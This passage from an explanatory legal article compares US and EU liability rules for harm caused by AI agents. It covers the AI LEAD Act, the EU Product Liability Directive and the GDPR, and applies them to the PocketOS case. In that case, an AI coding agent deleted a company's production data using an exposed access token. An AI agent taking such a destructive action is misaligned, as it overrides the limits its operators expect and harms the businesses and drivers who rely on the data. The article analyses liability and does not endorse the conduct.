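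An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, the attorney general, the states and private parties could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill also has a section on deployers and a title on unconscionable limits on liability. Of these bills, only this one seems to deal directly with the terms of service that engineers accept.

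### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and expressly includes AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software however the customer gets it, including software that runs on a supplier's servers, but excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

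An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court can consider whether the product keeps learning after its release and how it interacts with other products.

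Those things could be very hard to prove about an agent, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A vendor that kept no logs may struggle to rebut that presumption.

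Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap would not limit such a claim. A company can also count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's product. The pharmacy might fall into either group, depending on how much its engineer built. As an employee, she would not normally count as a manufacturer herself.

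The directive also has limits that matter a great deal for agents:

- Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't.
- The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data.
- Property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes doesn't count.
- Data doesn't count if anyone uses it for professional purposes, even if that isn't its only use.
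- A purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself.

The exclusion for data is the most important one here because most of the databases that engineers connect to agents belong to businesses, which cannot claim compensation under the directive when an agent deletes their data. The pharmacy's patients can claim if the wrong tablets make them ill, provided that defective software caused the injury.

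Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, under which it was never clear whether software counted as a product. It could be difficult to decide which rules apply to an agent that was released in 2025 and has changed every week since.

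The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. These claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

### PocketOS under both systems

Suppose a California court heard a case over the losses from the PocketOS deletion, and a similar deletion happened in an EU country after the directive took effect. The last two rows of the table change the facts so that drivers lose something private.

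| Who lost what | Likely claim in California | Likely claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS lost a working day | Against its suppliers, mainly under their contracts | Much the same, since a company can't use the directive |
| Rental firms lost Saturday's business | Against PocketOS under contract | Much the same |
| Drivers found no booking | Against the rental firm under contract | Much the same |
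| A driver permanently loses private photos | Uncertain | Against the maker of defective software, under the directive |
| A driver's licence number leaks | Under state privacy law, if the business is large enough | Under data protection law |

PocketOS would probably recover little in California. It got its data back, so its main losses were the time spent on repairs and anything it owed its customers. The terms it had accepted would limit claims against Cursor and Railway, and the economic loss rule would make it hard to avoid those limits by suing in negligence. Its best argument may be that it relied on misleading statements, such as Cursor's advertised guardrails or Railway's use of the word "backups". The suppliers would answer that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

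The rental firms have a simpler claim against PocketOS, because they paid it for a working booking system. PocketOS couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, though its contracts might cap what it owed. A negligence claim against Cursor or Railway would probably fail because the firms' losses were purely financial. The hacking statute wouldn't help anyone, since the agent used PocketOS's own token on PocketOS's own storage.

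For the fourth row, suppose PocketOS also offers an app where drivers can store holiday photos, and the agent permanently deletes them. An American driver would have to persuade a court that her photos count as property, then put a price on pictures with mostly sentimental value. The app's terms might also limit her claim to a few dollars.

A European driver could use the directive, because she is a natural person and the photos are private. She might argue that people are entitled to expect an app for storing photos to keep a separate backup. If the app was defective, PocketOS couldn't reduce what it owed her by showing that Railway contributed to the loss, though it could try to recover the money from Railway afterwards. She could claim the cost of recovering the photos, but compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. If Railway restored the photos free of charge,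 as it restored PocketOS's data, she would have no recovery cost to claim. She would have no claim for the photos if she used them in her work as a travel writer.

The directive doesn't cover the loss of privacy caused by a leak, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a duty to keep personal data secure. People can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a violation of the regulation. The security duty covers accidental destruction as well as leaks, so even the drivers in the original case might have a claim if poor security had caused them real harm.

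California's privacy law is narrower on this point. If poor security lets somebody steal certain unencrypted records, such as driving licence numbers, each person affected can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving any loss. The law only covers businesses above a certain size. For 10,000 drivers, the claims would come to at least $1 million. If the agent had deleted the same records without exposing them, the drivers could not claim under this provision.
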